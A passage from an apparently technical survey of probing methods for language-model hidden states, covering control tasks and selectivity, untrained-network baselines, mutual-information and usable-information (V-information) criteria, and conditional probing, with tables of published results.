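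*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) distinguishes two ways a probe can succeed. It can generalise, by using abstract information in the hidden state that corresponds to the label, or memorise, by identifying the word from its hidden state and outputting the label that word had in training. Testing on held-out sentences can't distinguish the two, because most of the words in those sentences also appear in the training data. Researchers could test the probe only on words absent from the training data, but these are mostly rare and not representative of the language.

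### The same probe on an untrained network

One check is to keep the probe and the labels but replace the network with an untrained one of the same architecture. Conneau and colleagues had already found that untrained LSTMs score surprisingly well. Zhang and Bowman (2018) investigated why in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and left others with random weights. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units then predicted part-of-speech tags in newspaper text. It also predicted supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. The table gives accuracy with all the probe's training data and with 1% of it (roughly 400 sentences).

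| Method | Tags, all data | Tags, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent label | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Probe on an untrained LSTM, layer 1 | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 62.0 |
| Probe on a bidirectional language model, layer 1 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

Training the network raises the probe's tagging accuracy by only about 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but by about 20 points when it is trained on 1% of the data. With that 1%, a probe on the untrained network does worse than simply looking up each word's most frequent tag.

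Zhang and Bowman argue that an untrained LSTM still mixes the vectors of neighbouring words into each hidden state, so a probe with enough examples can work out the neighbours and memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 moderately frequent words. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any of the trained ones. With few examples, the mixing seems to make tags harder to predict. A probe trained on 1% of the data predicted tags with 79.5% accuracy from the untrained network's random word vectors, before any mixing, which was 5 points higher than from its first layer.

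The amount of data can change which network scores higher. With all the data, the best autoencoder (an LSTM trained to reproduce its input) reached 93.1% on tags, slightly below the untrained LSTM. With 1% of the data, the same autoencoder reached 82.3%, about 8 points above the untrained LSTM.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test by using 100 random reinitialisations of the model instead of one or two. For a probe of spatial information, it randomised the transformer's blocks but kept the trained word embeddings, so the test isolates what the trained blocks add. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. The paper describes this improvement as slight, which is consistent with such a gap if the randomised models all score nearly the same.

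A baseline using an untrained network estimates how much the network's training adds to the probe's score, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise from the trained network.

### A random label for each word type

Hewitt and Liang keep the trained network and change the labels. For part-of-speech tags, their control task works as follows:

1. For each word type $v$ in the vocabulary, draw a random label $C(v)$ from the 45 tags, giving each tag the same probability as its share of the real labels.
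2. Replace the tag of every token with the label of its type. If the draw gives "saw" the label "preposition", both occurrences in "Anna saw a rusty saw" become prepositions.
3. Train a new probe on these labels, using the same hidden states, probe family and settings as before.
4. Test it on held-out sentences, whose words keep the labels drawn in step 1.

For a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the control labels are therefore $C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)$, and selectivity is the difference between two accuracies:

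$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Grammar doesn't help predict the control labels, so a probe has to recover the word type from the hidden state and remember its label. Each word type must keep the same label throughout. If every token had its own random label, no probe could beat guessing on the test set, and test accuracy wouldn't distinguish probes that can memorise from those that can't.

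For dependency edges, the real label of a word is the position of its head. Since sentences vary in length, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type a rule instead of a fixed position. The three equally likely rules attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. If the rule for "saw" is "first word", both occurrences attach to "Anna". The resulting edges usually don't form a tree, but this doesn't matter because they score each word separately.

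A probe that always followed one of the three rules would be right about a third of the time. Guessing is right less often on the tag control, so selectivities on the two tasks are not directly comparable.

### Results on ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated newspaper text. They used linear and MLP probes for tags, and bilinear and MLP probes for edges. By default, the MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and no probe had dropout or weight decay. The last two columns of the table give selectivity with other settings.

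| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | With 0.4 dropout | With settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Tags | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
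| Edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's running text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table shows that this figure belongs to the probe with dropout.)

On tags, the one-layer MLP probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points with the real labels and by 21.6 points with the random ones. The small advantage on real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech non-linearly, since the MLP probe could have gained it by memorising. On edges, the MLP probe's advantage is 3.3 points, which is harder to dismiss, but the probe learns the random rules slightly better than it learns real English syntax.

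Several changes made MLP probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer probe's accuracy on the tag control from 92.8% to 80.6%, with almost no loss on real tags. Weight decay of 0.1 cut accuracy on the edge control from 93.0% to 84.3%, but accuracy on real edges also fell, from 92.3% to 90.5%. Finding the right strength requires trying several values. Training on fewer sentences made probes more selective for tags but made the edge probes much less accurate.

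Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did little for MLP probes and made them slightly less selective on tags. But it worked well for the bilinear probe, raising real accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4% and lowering control accuracy from 82.4% to 73.7%. Early stopping made little difference on tags but helped the MLP probes somewhat on edges.

The number of weights is a bad guide to how much a probe can memorise. The MLP probe with ten hidden units gets 80.6% on the tag control, whereas a linear probe of rank 10, with the same number of weights, gets 64.0%. Even the full linear probe, with over four times as many weights, gets only 71.2%. Ten hidden units can memorise the random labels of so many tokens probably because a small number of common words make up most of any text, so a probe can do well without memorising labels for most of the vocabulary.

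Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot access some information about syntax trees, because MLP probes still predict edges more accurately when their settings are chosen for selectivity. But only the two-layer probe does so, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear probe, while the one-layer probe falls to 90.5%. The two-layer probe is also less selective (3.0 against 7.9), so memorisation could explain some of its remaining advantage.

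### Comparing layers

Earlier studies found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers to an untrained LSTM that takes ELMo's word vectors as input. In the table, control accuracy is the real accuracy minus the reported selectivity, and the MLP probe has one hidden layer.

| Hidden states | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
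|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 gives higher accuracy, but layer 2 gives higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use word identity to predict tags. The same reasoning applies to the untrained LSTM, whose accuracy with an MLP probe matches layer 2's. Word identity is harder to read from layer 2 than from the untrained LSTM, so a probe that tags as accurately from layer 2 must rely more on something else. The equal accuracies therefore don't show that ELMo's training contributed nothing to layer 2.

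They report that layer 2 has higher selectivity than layer 1 for all probes and both tasks, but on edges, the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. The difference is probably noise, since the same probe's real accuracy on layer 1 also varies between experiments, from 89.0% in the earlier one to 89.7% in this one.

On tags, layer 2's selectivity is higher only because control accuracy falls by 6.0 points while real accuracy falls by 0.6. A layer that discarded some information about word identity and learned nothing new about grammar could show the same pattern, so this comparison doesn't establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. The control measures how much the probe could memorise when memorising is the only way to predict the labels. A probe trained on real tags may be able to predict them more easily in other ways, so a selectivity of 26.0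 doesn't mean that only 26 of the 97.2 points reflect part of speech.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controlled baselines but think control tasks are the wrong kind. They object that the random labels remove the language's ambiguity. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best possible "probe" is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the training label for any word seen in training and the most frequent label for any other word. If 4% of test tokens are new words and the most frequent label is correct for 15% of those, the table is right 96.6% of the time ($1 - 0.04 \times 0.85$).

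Hewitt and Liang deliberately chose a control task that only memorisation can solve. But this means that selectivity subtracts accuracy on an unambiguous task, where each word always has the same label, from accuracy on an ambiguous one. In Zhang and Bowman's data, a lookup table gets only 89.9% of the real tags right, and the rest depend on context.

For properties that depend heavily on context, selectivity can be negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on 19 checkpoints from the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for both the distance from a word to its head and the word's depth in the syntax tree. They attribute this to how easily a linear probe can read word identity. Selectivity still rose steadily during training while control scores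 barely changed, so both properties were becoming easier to decode despite the negative values.

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning words is a large part of learning a language. The worry here is about what the probe has memorised, since it can learn from labelled sentences that "rusty" is an adjective even if the network doesn't represent adjectives as a category. Their objection would be a good reply to a different claim, that a network doesn't know English if it has merely memorised words. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task, because they take the aim of probing to be estimating mutual information.

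Finally, Pimentel and colleagues argue that low selectivity is no reason to prefer a less accurate probe. Hewitt and Liang had compared the errors of ten linear and ten MLP probes. The MLP probes often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combines separate signs of being plural and being a name into a distinction that ELMo doesn't represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead overall. The MLP probes were indeed better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But overall accuracy was 97.2% for the linear probes and 97.3% for the MLP probes, so this evidence doesn't favour either side much.

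*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states cannot encode random labels, so the probe must learn them itself. The paper's own method, which extracts tags by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% on a control task. That is only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The ELMo results also count against the assumption, because the same linear probe scores between 65.2% and 75.7% on the control task depending on which hidden states it reads. Control accuracy measures how easily a given probe can memorise words from a given layer, so it depends on both.

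Pimentel and colleagues are right that selectivity is a poor criterion for choosing a probe, since a probe that memorises less isn't necessarily more faithful. It is also a poor criterion for ranking layers. The control task is still useful for deciding what a high score rules out. If a probe gets 97% on real tags and 93% on random ones, its accuracy alone can't show that the layer has organised words by part of speech. The same accuracy on real tags with a much lower score on random ones is stronger evidence. It makes sense to report both accuracies, because the difference between them doesn't show which one changed.

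Pimentel and colleagues propose keeping the real labels and comparing hidden states with vectors that depend only on the word type. Their criterion may be close to selectivity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) derives very similar errors for the two when both use cross-entropy. In its experiments on English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation between accuracy-based selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' criterion was only 0.09 to 0.16. Correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were similarly low, at 0.06 to 0.18, so the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy seems to matter about as much as the choice of criterion.

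### When the test words are new

Control tasks have since become a routine check, and researchers often use them to justify a probe they have already chosen. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a transformer language model. The probe's accuracy was 96% on tags and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33 points, which they consider in line with accepted probes. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP probe had a selectivity of only 4.5 points. But Starace and colleagues used 17 tags instead of 45, and they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real one. Random labels may well take longer to learn, and if so, more training would have reduced the selectivity.

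Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, tested whether a probe could predict from BERT's hidden states which verbs can appear in sentences like "Jack sprayed the wall with paint", where "pour" can't replace "spray". They averaged each verb's hidden states over grammatical example sentences to get one vector for each of 343 verbs. Their linear probe was right for 98.5% of verbs. For the control task, they gave each verb a random yes or no, in the same proportions as the real labels. Selectivity was 42.0 points for the linear probe and 39.7 for the MLP probes, and they concluded that a linear probe was a good choice.

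The control task does little to support this conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Yi and colleagues used cross-validation, dividing the verbs into four groups and testing on each group after training on the other three. No probe was trained on the verbs it was tested on, so it could not have learned their random labels. The selectivities imply control accuracies of about 57% and 59%. Since 101 of the 343 verbs allow the pattern, guessing at random in the right proportions would get about 58%. Both probes were effectively guessing on the control task, and with so few verbs, chance could easily produce a difference of 2 points.

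Memorisation cannot explain the 98.5%, because the probes were tested on new verbs. They could still have memorised their training data, since each was trained on about 257 verbs, few enough for a hyperplane in 768 dimensions to reproduce almost any labelling.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives this as a reason for not using a control task. It probes language models for the number of times a character occurs in a word, and its training and test words don't overlap. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues did run controls when they probed for how often short sequences of tokens occur. Their test sequences were also all new, so the control probes did worse than predicting the average, with a negative $R^2$. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For some properties selectivity was above 1, the highest possible $R^2$, so in those cases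 it can't be the share of the property that the probe decoded.

A probe can memorise more than the identity of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict success or failure. A probe could score well by recognising the position and predicting its usual success rate. One control measures how well a probe can recognise positions by giving all the hidden states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using something other than position.

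## Total information and the information a probe family can use

Control tasks penalize a probe for being able to learn too much. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complicated it is. They see probing as a way to measure how much information a hidden state contains about a property, which a weak probe underestimates. Given that purpose, their argument is correct, but the same mathematics implies that the amount hardly ever differs between layers. Later work therefore measures the information that a particular probe family can use.

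### A lower bound from the probe's loss

Let $Z$ be the property and $R$ the hidden state (the letter $H$ traditionally stands for entropy). The entropy of $Z$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the label of a random token before seeing anything:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, some of the 16 tags are much more common than others, so the entropy is 3.61 bits, the same as for about 12 equally common tags.

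The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty left for a reader who sees the hidden state and knows the true probability of each tag given that state. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(z \mid r)$, but a probe gives estimates $q(z \mid r)$. Its cross-entropy loss splits into two parts if we multiply and divide by $p$ inside the logarithm:

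$$\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\log_2 q(Z \mid R)}_{\text{the probe's loss}} = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\log_2 p(Z \mid R)}_{H(Z \mid R)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\log_2 \frac{p(Z \mid R)}{q(Z \mid R)}}_{\text{average KL divergence}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they match. The probe's loss is therefore at least $H(Z \mid R)$, which gives

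$$I(Z;R) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{the probe's loss}$$

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. Suppose a hidden state belongs to a verb 90% of the time and to a noun otherwise, which leaves 0.47 bits of real uncertainty. A probe that gives "verb" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.80 bits on this state, and one that gives it 0.8 has an average loss of 0.52 bits. Both losses overstate the real uncertainty, but the second is closer to it.

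For English, the best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The hidden states therefore contain at least $3.61 - 0.23 = 3.38$ bits about the tag, or 94% of the uncertainty. The bound has some sampling error because 3.61 and 0.23 are both estimates from finite samples, and it holds only if the loss is measured on held-out text.

If the goal is to estimate mutual information, there is no reason to prefer a linear probe. The probe with the lower loss gives the better estimate, and the other probe does nothing to improve it.

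### Why layers rarely differ in total information

The trouble comes from a standard result called the data-processing inequality. For any function $g$,

$$I(Z; g(R)) \le I(Z;R)$$

An unrestricted reader who has $R$ can compute $g(R)$, so $g(R)$ can't provide more information than $R$ does. BERT's hidden states are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different hidden states, then the sentence is also a function of the hidden states, so it can't contain more information than they do, and the two amounts must be equal.

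Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in contextual hidden states is "nonsensical" under their own definition, since the answer is known in advance. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Conditional probing*. If a system numbers all sentences and represents each one only by its number, those numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do.

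In 2020, it was an assumption that different sentences always produce different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues defended it by arguing that a coincidence would be extremely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This argument is suggestive but not a proof, since a network could systematically map some sentences to the same vector.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the kind that processes text from left to right. Their argument considers two different prompts and the squared distance between the hidden states of their last tokens:

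- As a function of the model's weights, this distance is real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
- It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts.
- Random initialisation has zero probability of landing on a set with no volume.
- A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights, but it can't collapse it onto such a set. Training therefore preserves the result.

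In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The proof doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions, and rounding or activation functions with kinks could in principle give two prompts the same state. In a left-to-right model, a token's hidden state reflects only the text up to and including that token. In "Anna saw a rusty saw", the state at the first "saw" therefore contains as much information about the tag as the words "Anna saw", but nothing that the rest of the sentence would add.

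Total information can still differ between a word's input vector, which ignores the context, and its hidden states in later layers. It doesn't differ among those states, or between a trained transformer and an untrained one, because the proof also applies to random weights. Yet the earlier comparisons with untrained networks found large differences in probe accuracy, especially with little training data.

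Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's hidden states. At each position, it tries words from the vocabulary, runs the model on the text recovered so far plus the candidate, and keeps the candidate whose hidden state matches. Someone who recovers a sentence this way can then run the best available tagger on it. Mutual information includes everything that person could learn from the hidden state, although no small probe works this way.

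### Results in eleven languages

Despite these doubts, Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT adds to the identity of the word. They compared it with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. The difference, which they call the gain, is

$$I(Z;R) - I(Z;c(R)) = H(Z \mid c(R)) - H(Z \mid R)$$

where $c$ is a control function that finds the word to which the hidden state belongs and returns its fastText vector. For every estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen depths, widths and dropout rates, selected the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its loss on the test set.

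The table shows their results in bits. "Learned vectors" are a second control, in which the researchers train a separate vector for each word type together with the probe. The last column gives the gain for dependency labels, which describe a word's relation to its head (such as subject or object). The researchers computed the gains before rounding.

| Language | Tag entropy | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Loss with learned vectors | BERT's gain over fastText, tags | BERT's gain over fastText, dependencies |
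|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
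| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

The gain on tags is negative in six of the eleven languages, although the Telugu figure rounds to zero. If hidden states are distinct, the true gain can't be negative, because BERT's state determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to finite training data, which makes it hard for a probe to learn the necessary functions.

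In Turkish, at most 0.23 bits of uncertainty remain given the fastText vector, so at most 0.23 bits can remain given BERT's state. The BERT probe's loss was 0.36 bits, so at least 0.13 bits of that loss come from the probe and not from missing information. The positive gains are also unreliable as measurements of mutual information. Each is a difference between two lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low, depending on which bound is looser.

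A shortage of data doesn't fully explain which languages have negative gains. Marathi had the smallest training set, with 2,997 tokens, and a positive gain, while Finnish had 162,584 tokens and a negative one. (The Marathi test set had only 412 tokens, so its result is especially uncertain.)

The two controls show the same problem more clearly. As long as different words have different vectors, learned vectors and fastText vectors both identify the word, so they contain the same information about its tag. Yet the loss in Tamil is 1.57 bits with learned vectors and 0.47 with fastText vectors. The obvious explanation is that a learned vector is useless for a word that never appeared in training, whereas fastText already gives similar vectors to similar words. Mutual information doesn't measure this difference, even though it is important.

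On dependency labels, all the gains are positive, but the largest, in English, is only 12% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of what is needed to tag parts of speech is available from the word alone. They also conclude that perfect probes would reveal facts about language, such as how much the rest of the sentence helps determine a word's tag, but nothing about the hidden states. They recommend that future work define "ease of extraction", but do not attempt a definition.

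### How the gain relates to selectivity

The similarity that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* finds between the gain and selectivity comes from rearranging the decomposition above:

$$\text{loss} = H(Z) - I(Z;R) + \text{KL}$$

According to the paper, a low loss can therefore occur either because the hidden state is rich in information or because the probe has learned the task well enough to bring the KL term close to zero. The paper uses this point to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the two, which Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy.

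The equation doesn't really support this. Because the KL term can't be negative, a loss of 0.23 bits requires at least 3.38 bits of information and a KL term of at most 0.23 bits. A probe therefore can't make up for missing information by learning the task, and Pimentel and colleagues are right on this point. But Hewitt and Liang were asking how much of the task the probe learned itself, which the equation doesn't measure.

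The paper then applies the decomposition to a control task with labels $C$. Selectivity in bits is the control loss minus the real loss:

$$\big[H(C) - I(C;R) + \text{KL}_C\big] - \big[H(Z) - I(Z;R) + \text{KL}_Z\big]$$

If the control labels are independent of the hidden states, $I(C;R)$ is zero, which leaves $I(Z;R)$, a constant, and the difference between two KL terms. The estimated gain also equals a difference in information plus a difference between two KL terms. When the control function destroys all information about the property, the two criteria differ only by terms that don't depend on how well the probe performs on the real task.

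The equivalence holds for completely random controls, but the controls in the original papers don't meet these conditions. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a fixed label, so identifying the word from its hidden state also determines its control label. With perfect probes, the control loss would be zero and selectivity in bits would be $-H(Z \mid R)$, which is never positive, even though the true gain is never negative. A fastText vector doesn't remove the information about the tag either, since the word alone usually determines it.

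The paper's experiments covered more than 10,000 configurations of MLP probes on multilingual BERT. The rank correlations between the two criteria were low, but both led to similar practical advice. Small probes did well, a little weight decay helped, and stopping before 24,000 training steps could hurt. Probes with a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear probes on both criteria, even though one of the criteria was designed to penalise memorisation.

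### Information that a given family can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the kind of definition that Pimentel and colleagues had asked for. It replaces the unrestricted reader with one who must choose a function from a fixed set $\mathcal{V}$, called a predictive family. In a probing experiment, $\mathcal{V}$ is the probe family. Each function takes a hidden state, or a symbol $\varnothing$ meaning "no input", and returns a probability for each label.

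The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which ensures that a probe can ignore the hidden state. If some function in the family can output a certain set of probabilities, the family must also contain a function that outputs those same probabilities for every input, including $\varnothing$. Linear probes satisfy this condition because they can set all their weights to zero and let the biases determine the probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues point out that MLP probes satisfy it too. Linear probes without biases don't, because with zero weights they give every label the same probability.

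The family's uncertainty with and without the hidden state is the lowest average loss that any of its members can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Z)\big] \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\big]$$

Here $\inf$ means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum if some function attains it. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

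$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, it contains the one that outputs the true probabilities, and usable information then equals mutual information. With a smaller family, usable information depends on what that family can compute. It is zero if the property is independent of the hidden state, and it is never negative because of optional ignorance.

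The definition also covers probes for numerical properties. Xu and colleagues show that if the probe predicts a number with a linear function and assumes normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the best possible $R^2$ times the property's variance. Researchers who report $R^2$ for a linear probe are therefore reporting a rescaled version of usable information.

An ordinary probing experiment estimates usable information with almost no modification. Training searches for the best function in the family, and the test set estimates its average loss. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so, apart from sampling error, the result is too low. For linear and MLP probes with biases, the best prediction without input is simply the label frequencies, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = H(Z)$ and the quantities line up as follows:

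$$H(Z) - \text{trained probe's loss} \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) \;\le\; I(Z;R)$$

The 3.38 bits for English tags are thus a lower bound on both the total information and the information that MLPs of the sizes searched can use. The latter is much closer to what the experiment measured.

Usable information is also easier to estimate reliably. Estimators of mutual information are often unreliable for vectors with many coordinates, but Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error in estimating usable information for probe families of limited complexity. For linear regression with bounded inputs and weights, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

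### Why computation can add usable information

Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. A text classifier can predict the topic only from the decrypted version, so decryption increases the information the classifier can use.

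The same is true of the two-bit example, in which the property is the exclusive or of the subject's number and the verb's number. If all four combinations are equally common, the property has an entropy of 1 bit. The best logistic regression has a loss of 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is zero. An MLP probe can bring its loss as close to zero as we like, so it can use the full bit. Suppose the next layer keeps both bits and also stores their exclusive or in its own coordinate.

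| Hidden state | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by an MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's number only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject's number and verb's number | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both numbers and their exclusive or | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the linear probe distinguishes the last two rows, because its result depends on whether the network has already compared the subject and verb. The MLP probe can make that comparison itself.

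In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) measured how usable information changes across the layers of small networks. They trained the networks on a task in which the input describes a checkerboard and two coloured targets, one on the left and one on the right. The correct answer is the direction of the target that matches the board's dominant colour. With two colours, this is another exclusive or, because the direction depends on both the dominant colour and which side each target is on.

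They defined usable information as the label's entropy minus the test loss of a small neural network trained to decode it. This is the left-hand side of the chain of inequalities above, so it depends on how well the decoder was trained as well as on its family. In the two-colour version, the last layer of the trained network contained nearly 1 bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the colour. In versions with 10 and 20 colours, usable information increased in deeper layers for the direction and decreased for the colour. Mutual information with the direction can't increase from one layer to the next, so at least the first trend must come from a change in the form of the information.

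The second trend is harder to interpret. The decoder's failure to find the colour could mean that the network had discarded it or that the decoder couldn't read it. The smallest network could plausibly have discarded the colour, because its last layer had only three units and an activation function that sets negative values to zero.

### When a larger family can use less

A larger probe family can have less usable information than a smaller family it contains. Usable information is the loss without the hidden state minus the loss with it. Enlarging the family can't raise either loss, since every function in the smaller family is still available. But if it lowers the loss without the hidden state more than the loss with it, usable information falls.

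Suppose 90% of words are verbs and the hidden state determines exactly which ones. The entropy of the verb label is 0.47 bits. A small probe family can only answer "certainly a verb", "certainly not" or "fifty-fifty". Without input, its best answer is "fifty-fifty", with a loss of 1 bit, because a certain answer has infinite loss whenever it is wrong. With the hidden state, its loss is zero, so it has 1 bit of usable information. The family of all functions has only 0.47 bits, because even without input it can assign "verb" a probability of 90%, which reduces its starting loss to 0.47 bits.

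A larger family always has at least as much usable information as a smaller one it includes if both predict equally well without the hidden state. Linear and MLP probes with biases meet this condition because both can output the label frequencies. The linear–MLP gap in bits is then the linear family's lowest loss minus the MLP family's. It can't be negative if the MLP family includes the linear one, which requires a wide enough hidden layer. If a trained MLP probe still has a higher test loss than the linear probe, the cause must be its training or the finite data.

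Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, applied the same idea to comparing layers of image classifiers. They predicted one layer's hidden state from another's, using three nested families of maps. The most restrictive allowed only rotations and reflections, the next added a change of scale, and the last allowed any affine map. Across thousands of pairs of layers, the share of variance explained rose with each larger family in every pair. The best map in a larger family must explain at least as much variance as the best map in a smaller one, so the result mainly confirms that the maps were trained well enough. Two layers can therefore look different when compared using one family and nearly the same using another.

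### What a hidden state adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline from a probe's score, such as the score of a probe on the word's input vector, as Pimentel and colleagues did with fastText. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing and show how it can mislead. For example, a hidden state might record a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word. The state would be very informative for "saw" as a noun, but would record nothing for most words. A probe on this state would do worse than a probe on the word alone, so the baselined score would be negative, even though the state contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

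Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe gets the baseline joined to the hidden state, and the other gets the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. With cross-entropy as the score, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, R)$$

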